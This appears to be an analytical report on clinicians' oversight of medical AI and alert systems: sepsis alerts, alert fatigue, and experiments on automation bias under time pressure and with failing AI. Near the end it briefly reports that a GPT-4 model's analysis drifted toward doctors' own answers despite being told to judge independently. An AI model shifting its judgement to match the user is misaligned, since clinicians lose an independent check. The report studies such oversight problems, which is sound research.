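Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system*, studied the use of TREWS at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89 percent of alerts and confirmed 38 percent of those they evaluated. By comparison, the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It suggests that TREWS did better largely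 because nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it. This is plausible, but the commentary also notes that the two systems differ in their training data, definition of sepsis and the support hospitals gave them.

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at a 285-bed community hospital that used TREWS. The hospital's previous alert popped up whenever a patient met a simple set of criteria. The clinicians described TREWS as a partner, not a substitute for their own judgement. They came to trust it through experience and the endorsement of colleagues, even though few understood how it worked.

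Clinicians at the five hospitals were also more likely to respond to a TREWS alert if they had dealt with one before. Seeing a confirmed case may have shown them that the alerts can be useful, though the clinicians who answered early may simply have been more inclined to answer. In Haifa, by contrast, use fell as the weeks passed.

Among patients with sepsis, the median time to the first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This suggests that clinicians who confirmed an alert had usually decided to treat the patient and were not just clearing the screen. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* gives the mortality figures from a study by Adams and colleagues (2022). Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, in-hospital mortality after statistical adjustment was 3.3 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation (95 percent confidence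 interval 1.7 to 5.1), or 18.7 percent lower in relative terms. Together, the two figures imply a mortality of about 17.6 percent without prompt confirmation and 14.3 percent with it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would prevent one death for roughly every 30 patients.

Nobody randomised which alerts clinicians answered promptly. A clinician on a quiet shift can answer an alert quickly, and can also examine the patient sooner, notice falling blood pressure and follow up test results. Adjusting for how ill the patients were doesn't remove differences in how busy or attentive the staff were.

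A simple example shows how this could produce the observed result. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis arrive in quiet periods, of whom 12 percent die, and 1,000 arrive in busy periods, of whom 20 percent die. Suppose also that staff promptly confirm 80 percent of alerts in quiet periods and 40 percent in busy ones, and that confirming an alert has no effect.

| | Alert confirmed promptly | Alert not confirmed promptly |
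|---|---|---|
| Patients in quiet periods | 800 | 200 |
| Patients in busy periods | 400 | 600 |
| Deaths | 96 + 80 = 176 | 24 + 120 = 144 |
| Mortality | 14.7% | 18.0% |

In this example, mortality differs by 3.3 points even though the alerts have no effect. Producing that difference requires a large gap in mortality between quiet and busy periods, so workload probably does not explain the whole association, but it could easily explain part of it. Patients with typical symptoms may add to the bias, because their alerts are easier to confirm and their sepsis may be easier to treat. However, if staff respond fastest to the sickest patients, the comparison would understate the benefit of the alerts.

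All the patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the comparison also cannot show how many lives the hospitals saved by introducing it. A trial in which each hospital switched on the alerts on a randomly chosen date would address both problems. If it also recorded staffing and patient numbers, it could show whether the benefit persisted on busy shifts.

### Duke's monitoring nurses

Duke University Hospital's emergency department receives about 80,000 visits a year, and more than 20 percent of the adults admitted through it develop sepsis by the hospital's definition. The hospital built a model called Sepsis Watch, which estimates every hour the chance that a patient will meet that definition within the next four hours.

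Experience with an earlier alert system suggested to the design team that frontline staff with alert fatigue might be the wrong people to receive the predictions, according to *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Duke instead sent the predictions to its rapid response nurses, who normally attend patients whose condition is deteriorating. A nurse watches a dashboard of emergency patients, reviews the chart of anyone at high risk and phones the treating doctor, who decides whether to start treatment.

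The doctor no longer has to sort through the alerts. In the 400-patient example above, the monitoring nurse receives 18 alerts per shift, about two of them correct. If she reads each chart, keeps the correct alerts and dismisses three-quarters of the false ones, she makes about six calls. More than one call in three would then concern a patient with sepsis, compared with one alert in eight. This improvement depends on her having time to read the charts. At ten minutes each, they would take three hours of an ordinary shift and seven hours at the pandemic rate.

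Monitoring in the emergency department also helps. If 20 percent of patients had sepsis, Epic's first model would have a positive predictive value of 33 percent instead of 12, with the same sensitivity and specificity. The actual sepsis rate on the dashboard would be lower, because many emergency patients go home, but the calculation shows how much a hospital can reduce false alerts by monitoring a group in which sepsis is common.

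Elish and Watkins (2020) carried out fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society and found that the programme's telephone calls required considerable skill. The model gave no reasons for a high score, so nurses looked in the chart for evidence that would persuade the doctor. They also had to judge when to call and how to phrase the warning, because they were suggesting a diagnosis to a busy doctor on another team who might not know them. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call this "repair work", the effort of fitting a new technology into the organisation it disrupts. The work was essential to the service, but people who had not done it were largely unaware of it.

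*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, based on interviews with 15 emergency doctors and rapid response nurses, similarly found that the nurses had developed their own ways of communicating the model's output to doctors. Both groups had gaps in their knowledge of the model, and information did not always flow between them, which made this harder.

A hospital that copies the software without the team would therefore lose much of what makes it usable. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model's predictions in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system, but not whether nurses there would have the time and authority to make the calls. Staffing one such post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or nearly five nurses working 36 hours each, before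 holidays and sickness. Duke avoided some of this cost by using an existing team. But a rapid response nurse may have to leave the dashboard for an emergency, most likely when the hospital is busy. A hospital therefore has to name someone to take over the screen, and include the nurse's checking time in its review budget.

### Why clinicians override alerts

Sepsis alerts are a small share of the alerts clinicians receive, and most research on overrides concerns drug warnings. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, found override rates from 49 to 96 percent. The range is wide partly because hospitals choose different warnings and set them to appear at different levels of risk, so one hospital's override rate is a poor predictor of another's.

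Clinicians might develop alert fatigue because they have too much to process, or because they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians.

The number of patients a clinician saw had no clear effect on whether they accepted alerts, but each additional reminder in a single visit reduced the likelihood of acceptance by 30 percent. If that effect compounds, a clinician who receives four reminders in a visit is about a third as likely to accept a given one as a clinician who receives one. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. However, responses to newly introduced reminders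 didn't decline over time, as they would have if clinicians were simply becoming used to them.

These results suggest that hospitals should first remove repeated alerts, which is more practical than reducing patient numbers. They don't show that time pressure is harmless, because Ancker and colleagues measured workload by counting visits and patients, which doesn't show when a clinician had no time to read a reminder. Primary care clinicians also see patients by appointment, whereas a ward doctor may have two patients deteriorating at once.

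*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) reports interviews in which hospital staff said they dismissed alerts for reasons including time pressure, poor timing and irrelevance to their role. One said that alerts often appeared when clinicians opened a patient's chart with "a very specific goal" and updating something else was not a priority. The same person would have welcomed an alert when all of a patient's blood results were back, because they would not have had to remember to check. Staff thus judged an alert partly by whether it helped with the task they were already doing. The interviews can't establish how common each cause is, but they help explain why counting alerts doesn't fully measure the burden.

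The wider evidence on hospital monitoring is mostly unfavourable. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable devices and classed the effects as negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. These devices differ from sepsis models, but nurses using either must sort a few real warnings from many false ones.

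### When an override is correct

Many alerts deserve to be dismissed. Nanji and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* that clinicians overrode about 53 percent of drug alerts. The researchers judged about 53 percent of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians declined to confirm 62 percent of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, and most of those decisions may have been sound.

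A high share of a clinician's overrides can be correct even if the clinician exercises no judgement. If 1,000 sepsis alerts have a positive predictive value of 12 percent, 120 of them are correct. A clinician who dismisses 880 of the alerts at random, without reading any, will be right in about 774 cases, or 88 percent. An auditor might well be satisfied with that rate, but the clinician will also have dismissed alerts for about 106 of the 120 patients with sepsis.

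A hospital should therefore calculate separately how often clinicians override correct alerts and how often they override incorrect ones. Careful clinicians will override a much smaller share of the correct alerts, while clinicians who dismiss alerts unread will override both kinds at the same rate. Comparing the two rates on quiet and busy shifts would show whether clinicians' judgement deteriorates under time pressure. The hospital would need to follow up patients whose alerts were dismissed, including those who became ill several days later.

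Even correct overrides take time. At Michigan's positive predictive value, staff dismiss about seven false alerts for each correct one, which takes about 21 minutes at three minutes per alert. Duke moved its alerts to a monitoring team, which spares the treating doctor most of this work, but the team still has to do it.

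## Pathologists estimating tumour cells against the clock

The studies in Haifa and in the American hospitals observed clinicians on working shifts, where lack of time coincided with fatigue, crowding and differences between patients. An experiment can vary the time and hold the rest roughly constant. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Emely Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 people who work in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue. The group consisted of 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician staff member, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience.

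The task was to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Pathologists do this before a laboratory tests a tumour's DNA for mutations, because the test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and report a false negative, and the patient may receive the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

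### How the experiment worked

Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches of breast and bowel cancer on a website with a zoom function. Two weeks later they assessed the same patches again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the patches had a ten-second countdown, and the website restricted what participants could do once the time ran out.

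The wrong advice came from a real AI, which detected the cells in each patch, classified them as tumour or other, and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. The researchers had trained it on images from only one of the three collections used in the experiment. It was highly accurate on about half of the patches but substantially overestimated or underestimated the percentage on the rest. Using these errors is more realistic than inventing wrong answers, since hospitals also use AI on images that differ from its training data. The screen showed which cells the AI had detected, along with example images to explain its output, so participants could check its advice.

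The AI round always came second, so some of the improvement in that round could be due to practice, although the two-week gap makes this less likely.

### Average accuracy

The table shows how far the estimates were from the reference values, in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 | 1.7 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 | 0.5 |

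Participants were more accurate with the AI, and the difference was statistically significant. The time limit also seemed to do less harm when they had the AI, but the evidence is weak. A test of whether the AI changed the effect of the limit gave P = 0.46, so chance could easily have produced the pattern. Even the increase of 1.7 points without AI was only just significant (P = 0.045), on a test that looked only for harm.

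### Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it and the reference value fell on the same side of 25 percent, the minimum share of tumour cells that one common sequencing method needs. They recorded automation bias when a participant's first estimate was correct, the AI's was wrong, and the participant's second estimate was wrong too.

This happened in 38 of 560 AI-aided estimates, or about 7 percent. That total includes cases where this error was impossible because the AI was right or the participant's first estimate was wrong. The rate among cases with a correct first estimate and wrong advice would be higher, and would better measure how well people catch an AI's errors. If there were 140 such cases, for example, participants would have abandoned a correct judgement in 27 percent of them.

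In another 29 cases, correct advice led participants to change a wrong estimate to a correct one. Switching to the AI's side therefore did slightly more harm than good when measured by the 25 percent threshold, even though the average error fell. Both can be true because an estimate can become much more accurate without crossing the threshold, or cross it by moving only two points.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24 percent might well estimate 27 percent two weeks later without any advice. A second round without AI would have shown how often this happens, but the experiment did not include one.

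The number of reversals was the same with and without the time limit, at 19 out of 280 estimates in each condition. With so few cases, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a decrease of four percentage points to an increase of four, so a real increase from 7 to 10 percent could have gone unnoticed.

The errors in these cases averaged 27.8 points under the time limit, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe but not more frequent. However, the estimates varied so much that a rough confidence interval for the 8.4-point difference runs from errors about 4 points smaller under the limit to 21 points larger. The effect is therefore worth investigating further but is not established.

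### The weight of advice

Researchers who study how people use advice often calculate the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, the AI gives 40, and the pathologist settles on 30. The weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the person ignored the advice and 1 means they adopted it completely. If the true value is 18 percent, this is also automation bias, because the pathologist has moved from the correct side of 25 percent to the wrong one.

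The weight is negative if someone moves away from the advice. If the pathologist had gone from 20 to 10, it would be −0.5. Rosbach and colleagues therefore divided the size of the change from the first estimate by that change plus the remaining distance to the advice, which always gives a value between 0 and 1. This version equals the original weight when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. But the move from 20 to 10 would now score 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25, which looks like mild reliance on the advice even though the pathologist moved away from it.

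By this measure, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it (P = 0.017). Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, and random changes raise the score, so part of the increase may not be reliance. A second analysis, which accounted for the direction of changes, predicted each final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's. Under the time limit, the AI's influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the first estimate's influence fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This supports the finding, although the analysis did not test whether the change in influence could be due to chance.

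The increase in reliance is too small to explain the larger errors. When the AI and the pathologist disagree by 20 points, raising the weight from 0.48 to 0.54 moves the final estimate by 1.2 points. Moving it by 8.4 points would require a disagreement of 140 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Reliance may have risen much more than average in those 19 cases, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

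Relying more on the AI may also have been a reasonable response to the pathologists' own estimates becoming less accurate. If two estimates have independent errors and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight for the advice is the square of one's own typical error divided by the sum of the squares of both typical errors. If the AI's typical error is 13.6 points, the same as an unhurried participant's, the best weight is 0.50. When the time limit raises the participant's error to 15.3 points, the best weight rises to 15.3² ÷ (15.3² + 13.6²), or 0.56. This increase is the same size as the one in the experiment, and it changes little if the AI is somewhat better or worse than assumed.

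A sensible average can still lead to harm in particular cases, so it matters whether people can tell good advice from bad. The participants could do so to some extent. The AI's influence on the final estimate was 0.74 when its advice was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so participants did not fully disregard the worse advice. Part of the gap between the two figures probably reflects people correcting their own poor first estimates on a second look.

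### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The study grouped them into four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 from each band to the next. The estimated difference between the least and most experienced is 0.18, three times the effect of the time limit. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the result is weak evidence about beginners. Relying less on the AI also means using less of its good advice.

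Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale. In the AI round, though, each extra point of confidence went with 0.08 more reliance. Average confidence rose from 3.3 without the AI to 3.6 with it. It is hard to tell which came first, since confidence in the AI may lead people to follow it, but agreeing with it may also make them more confident. A hospital shouldn't take a clinician's confidence in an AI-aided answer as evidence that the clinician has checked it.

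### Experiments that found more reliance

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 members of the public whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

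Participants changed their answer in 17.7 percent of trials after a two-second view, compared with 14.8 percent after ten seconds. Hua and colleagues point out that at least part of this increase came from less accurate first answers. The reported averages imply that first answers were right about 63 percent of the time after two seconds and 68 percent after ten. If participants' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they would have disagreed with it in about 39 and 35 percent of trials, and therefore deferred to it in roughly 45 percent of disagreements after the short view and 42 percent after the long one. The shorter view mostly made them disagree with the system more often and hardly changed how often they deferred when they disagreed.

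The system's advice raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 percent overall, still well below what the system achieved alone. When the system was wrong, participants often abandoned correct answers, especially if they were unsure. They changed to the system's wrong answer in 33 percent of trials where they had been guessing, but in only 7 percent where they had been certain. Time pressure did not significantly increase how many wrong answers they accepted, but the system made only two errors at each viewing time. In an earlier version of the experiment, with photographs that proved easier to match, the pattern was similar but not statistically significant.

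*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes another laboratory experiment with similar results. Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, people tended to comply with the aid and matched or exceeded its performance. Relying on it more helped in this experiment because the aid was so accurate.

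In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft had people accept or reject an automated recommendation about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants detected fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, because it concerns missed errors and not just how often people agreed with the automation.

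### Experiments that did not

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no sign that time pressure increased reliance on an automated aid. Forty-five novices searched X-rays of bags for guns and knives, with five or ten seconds per bag. In half of the trials, an aid that was right 85 percent of the time indicated whether the bag contained a weapon. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4 to 83.7 percent, but its effect did not depend on whether participants had the aid.

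Participants did slightly better without the aid, so they had good reason not to rely on it more. Rieger and colleagues also suggest that earlier experiments set much stricter time limits, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the automation.

An earlier luggage experiment is harder to interpret. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave participants 4.5 or 9 seconds. Time pressure reduced aided performance when the advice came before participants inspected the bag, but not when it came afterwards. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, whereas Salatino and colleagues describe participants accepting many of the aid's wrong recommendations. The main results don't show whether time pressure makes people rely on the aid more or less, because they concern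 accuracy, which can fall when people follow bad advice or when they reject good advice.

*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, a later study by the same two researchers, found signs of greater reliance in a simulated search of medical images. People inspected less of the image when they were under time pressure and had an aid. Measuring reliance only by people's answers would miss this, because a person can check less and still give the same answer as before.

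### What might reconcile the findings

The table compares the three experiments that are easiest to set side by side.

| | Limits compared | Accuracy of the advice | Could people check it? | Effect of time pressure on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | 10 seconds or none | High on about half the patches | Yes, against the tissue and the marked cells | Weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54 |
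| Hua and colleagues | 2, 5 or 10 seconds | 92.3% | No, the faces had gone | Changed answers rose from 14.8% to 17.7% |
| Rieger and colleagues | 5 or 10 seconds | 85% | Yes, by searching the bag | No detectable change |

One possible explanation is how much time pressure weakens people's own judgement compared with the advice. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) gave 24 trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology 60 multiple-choice cases without AI assistance. They answered 73.2 percent correctly without a time limit but only 49.6 percent with one. The timed questions were different and apparently harder, since AI models, which don't feel rushed, also did worse on them. Adjusted for difficulty, the trainees' timed accuracy was 56.5 percent. The study didn't measure reliance, but doctors whose accuracy drops that far would have good reason to rely on accurate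 advice.

The time needed to verify the advice could also matter. Participants in the luggage experiment who had ten seconds took about six and a half seconds to clear an empty bag correctly. A five-second limit shortened that search but left time for a partial check. The face-matching participants couldn't check the system once the photographs had gone, so unlimited time to answer would not have helped them. Pathologists fall in between, because they can form an impression of a patch and notice badly marked areas in ten seconds, but counting the cells in a 400-cell patch at two per second would take more than three minutes.

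If this explanation is right, time pressure should increase reliance most when the advice is quick to read, slow to verify and more accurate than a hurried person. It should have little effect when the person can still check the advice or has no reason to prefer it. If the advice is slow to read, people may skip it, as the doctors in Haifa increasingly did. None of these experiments varied verification time separately from the time limit, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving participants equally accurate advice that takes either two or twenty seconds to verify, under both short and long time limits.

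### From ten seconds to a ten-hour shift

In a web experiment, researchers can compare the same person with and without a time limit, on cases with known answers. Hospitals rarely know the right answer for every case, and they can't ethically give clinicians wrong advice about patients to see who notices. The pathology experiment gives reasonable evidence that experienced professionals move towards an AI's estimate even when it is worse than their own, and somewhat weaker evidence that a short time limit increases this tendency.

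The experiment can't show how the tendency develops over a working day. Each participant assessed ten patches with AI under the countdown, which amounts to 100 seconds of time pressure. That is too short for participants to experience the fatigue of a late shift or gain the familiarity that comes from using the same AI for months.

Pathologists also usually face too many specimens rather than a countdown for each one, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge. A pathologist with 60 specimens can spend less time on the easy ones and save ten minutes for a difficult one, which a fixed limit per specimen prevents. That freedom doesn't necessarily reduce the pressure. Hua and colleagues cite research in which a limit on the whole task harmed performance more than a limit on each item. People may spend too long on early cases, or hurry through all of them because they don't know what is still to come.

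The 7 percent figure can't be applied to a hospital either. It depends on an AI that made substantial errors on about half of the patches, and on how many of those patches were close to 25 percent. With a more accurate AI, participants would have fewer chances to go wrong, but they might also trust it more and check it less. The website left out the patient's clinical history and other views of the tissue, both of which can help a pathologist recognise a wrong estimate. Since no patient's treatment depended on the answers, participants may have taken less care than they would at work.

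## Physicians using a heart-sound AI as it failed

Clinical AI can get worse after staff have learned to rely on it, for example because of a technical fault or a change in the data it receives. Schlicker and colleagues tested whether physicians would notice. They gave 48 participants an AI that classified heart sounds and lowered its accuracy in steps from 90 percent to zero.

### How the experiment worked

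Participants listened to 40 recordings, half of them abnormal, and classified each as normal or abnormal. The screen showed the patient's age group and sex, where on the chest the sound was recorded, and two visual displays of the sound. The recordings came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. Most of its errors in the second and third blocks were false alarms. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

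Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened first, gave an answer and their confidence in it, and could change both after seeing the AI's answer. Answering first is a form of cognitive forcing, and the researchers expected it to help people reject wrong advice.

Before they started, participants learned that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation tests. They were not warned that it would get worse, and the published procedure includes no feedback on which answers were correct.

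### What happened as the AI got worse

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, which means they overruled some of its correct answers. In the later blocks, they did better than the failing AI but worse than unaided physicians. The unaided comparison uses the initial answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer, and these stayed about equally accurate throughout.

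Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy in that block equals the share of wrong answers they rejected. They rejected 58 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Those who judged first rejected 52 percent, compared with 65 percent of those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers expected the opposite, but this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. It is safer to conclude that judging first brought no detectable benefit.

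After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5 percent) volunteered that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5 percent) said that it had. The second figure may be too high, since the question suggests that something changed.

After the AI had been wrong ten times in a row, participants' average trust in it had fallen only from 3.4 to a neutral 3.0 on a five-point scale. Among those who judged first, confidence in their own unaided answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the software.

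They also propose two possible standards for successful oversight: the physician and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the physician alone. Participants missed the first standard in the first block. In the later blocks they met it only because the AI had become so poor, and they missed the second standard. A hospital using only the first standard would have concluded that oversight improved as the AI failed.

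### Limits of the experiment

The 48 "physicians" were 18 final-year medical students, 19 residents and 11 experienced doctors. The study found no effect of experience on the results, but it included so few experienced doctors that it could have missed one.

The experiment had no time limit and did not vary workload, so it can't show how much time pressure weakens physicians' checks on the AI. It does show that physicians can miss a serious failure even when they have as much time as they want. A doctor at the bedside would have more information, such as the patient's symptoms and vital signs, which might make a wrong answer easier to notice.

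The failure was also unusually fast and severe. A real fault might affect only some patients or come and go, which would make it harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, but the accuracy of the unaided answers stayed steady, which suggests that tiredness had little effect. The displays in the last block were mismatched, but participants saw the same displays when they gave their unaided answers, so the mismatch alone probably doesn't explain why their final answers were worse.

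### Why one reviewer rarely notices a change in the error rate

If an AI's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent and a clinician reviews 20 cases, the number of errors she sees depends heavily on chance, even if she learns the right answer to each.

| Errors in 20 cases | At a 5% error rate | At a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% |
| One | 38% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 61% |

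If she reports a problem whenever she sees two or more errors, she will raise a false alarm in 26 percent of such periods when nothing has changed, and will miss the doubling 39 percent of the time. Two or more errors are also weak evidence that the software has deteriorated this much, raising a prior chance of 5 percent to only about 11 percent.

A clinician who misses some errors is less likely to notice that the error rate has doubled. If she catches half of the errors, she has only a 26 percent chance of noticing two or more in 20 cases after the doubling. A perfect reviewer would have the same chance if the error rate had not changed.

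The AI's accuracy changed too much for chance to explain why participants in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice. An AI that was 96 percent accurate would make four or more errors in fewer than one in 2,000 ten-case blocks. Anyone who knew the right answers would have had good reason to be suspicious by the end of the second block.

Without the right answers, a reviewer sees only disagreements, and a disagreement can be the fault of either side. If the physician is right in a share *h* of cases, the AI in a share *a*, and their errors are unrelated, they disagree in this share of cases:

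disagreement = *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*a*

The table shows the expected numbers for a physician who is right 75 percent of the time, a figure chosen for illustration.

| AI accuracy | AI errors in 20 cases | Disagreements in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 8 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 0% | 20 | 15 |

When the AI's error rate doubles from 5 to 10 percent, this physician sees one more disagreement in 40 cases. Even when the AI's errors rise from two to eight, disagreements rise only from six to nine. A physician who believes the AI is 96 percent accurate will reasonably attribute most disagreements to her own mistakes, which fits the early fall in confidence.

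In practice, physicians often learn the right answer late or never. An ultrasound scan might settle whether a heart sound was abnormal, but the result may come weeks later and go to a different doctor. Patients whom both the AI and the physician consider normal may not have a scan, so the reviewer may never learn of the errors that matter most.

According to a 2026 commentary summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, meaningful oversight requires knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. The participants could take their time and overrule the AI with one click, but they lacked current knowledge of the system because their only accuracy figure was out of date.

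### Whether judging first helps

Earlier experiments gave good reason to expect a benefit from judging a case before seeing the AI's advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had judged first performed better and followed its advice less often, though they still showed some automation bias. Green and Chen asked people to predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's and then revised it.

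The experiments by Agudo and colleagues also show how the benefit of judging before seeing the AI's advice can disappear. In the first, 150 members of the public judged whether defendants were guilty from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI that was wrong in one case out of three. On the case the AI got wrong, 66 percent of participants who had not yet seen its advice judged correctly, compared with 37 percent of those who had. The first group then saw the wrong advice and could confirm or change their verdict. After that, only 43 percent were correct, compared with 34 percent of the group that had started with the AI, and the difference was not statistically significant.

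The large gap therefore measures the harm of seeing wrong advice, and most of the gap disappeared once everyone had seen that advice. Similarly, in the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first gave final answers that were less accurate than their first ones. In the last block, every switch to the AI's answer replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) also tested both orders, using a language model. The study randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after making their own assessment of complex written cases. Average scores were 85 percent for doctors who saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent for those who judged first, a difference that chance could explain. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (P = 0.026). After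 seeing the AI's opinion, doctors who had judged first improved their answers on the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

This trial is weak evidence about catching AI errors, because the AI was highly accurate and the researchers did not add errors deliberately. When the AI's advice is usually right, seeing it early helps, and having people judge first can make them less accurate because they hold on to their own view. Judging first is more useful when the AI is often wrong, but that is also when a hospital is least likely to know it needs the procedure.

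The studies support having clinicians judge a case before seeing the AI's answer as a way to get an independent opinion, but give only mixed support for it as protection against wrong advice. Recording that first judgement may also help preserve skills, and would let a hospital see how often clinicians change their answers after seeing the AI's. The AI's opinion has to be independent too, and Everett and colleagues found signs that their model's analysis shifted towards the doctor's answer when the doctor had already entered it, even though the model was instructed to analyse the case independently first.

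### The time it takes to judge first

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when the AI went first and 688 seconds when they judged first. The difference of 57 seconds was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the instructions in every case, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant (P = 0.016).

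Judging first took 9 to 15 percent longer, which would add 19 to 31 minutes over 20 such cases in a shift. These were long cases, and a first answer about a heart sound would take far less time.

All six participants who didn't follow the instructions were among the 43 assigned to judge the case before consulting the AI. Some pasted in only the case, without their own assessment. They did this in a paid one-hour session with a facilitator present, so shortcuts would probably be more common on a busy shift. A clinician in a hurry could also enter any answer to unlock the AI's, without thinking about the case independently.

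### Radiologists who received the wrong category

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues that predates the heart-sound experiment, had radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Moderately experienced readers were correct 81.3 percent of the time when given correct suggestions and 24.8 percent when given wrong ones, doing almost as badly with wrong suggestions as inexperienced readers. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how the radiologists would have performed unaided.

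A later pilot study in *Radiology* compared readers' performance with and without a commercial AI and tracked their eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers assessed 60 mammography cases without AI and again with it six weeks later. In cases where the AI had missed a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. They also made slightly fewer eye fixations per second on these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47.

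False alarms did not have the same effect. On cancer-free images that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. The marks carried suspicion scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area they would otherwise have flagged. Readers can also check a wrong mark, whereas nothing prompts them to look again for a cancer the AI missed. Checking marks takes time, however, and median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more.

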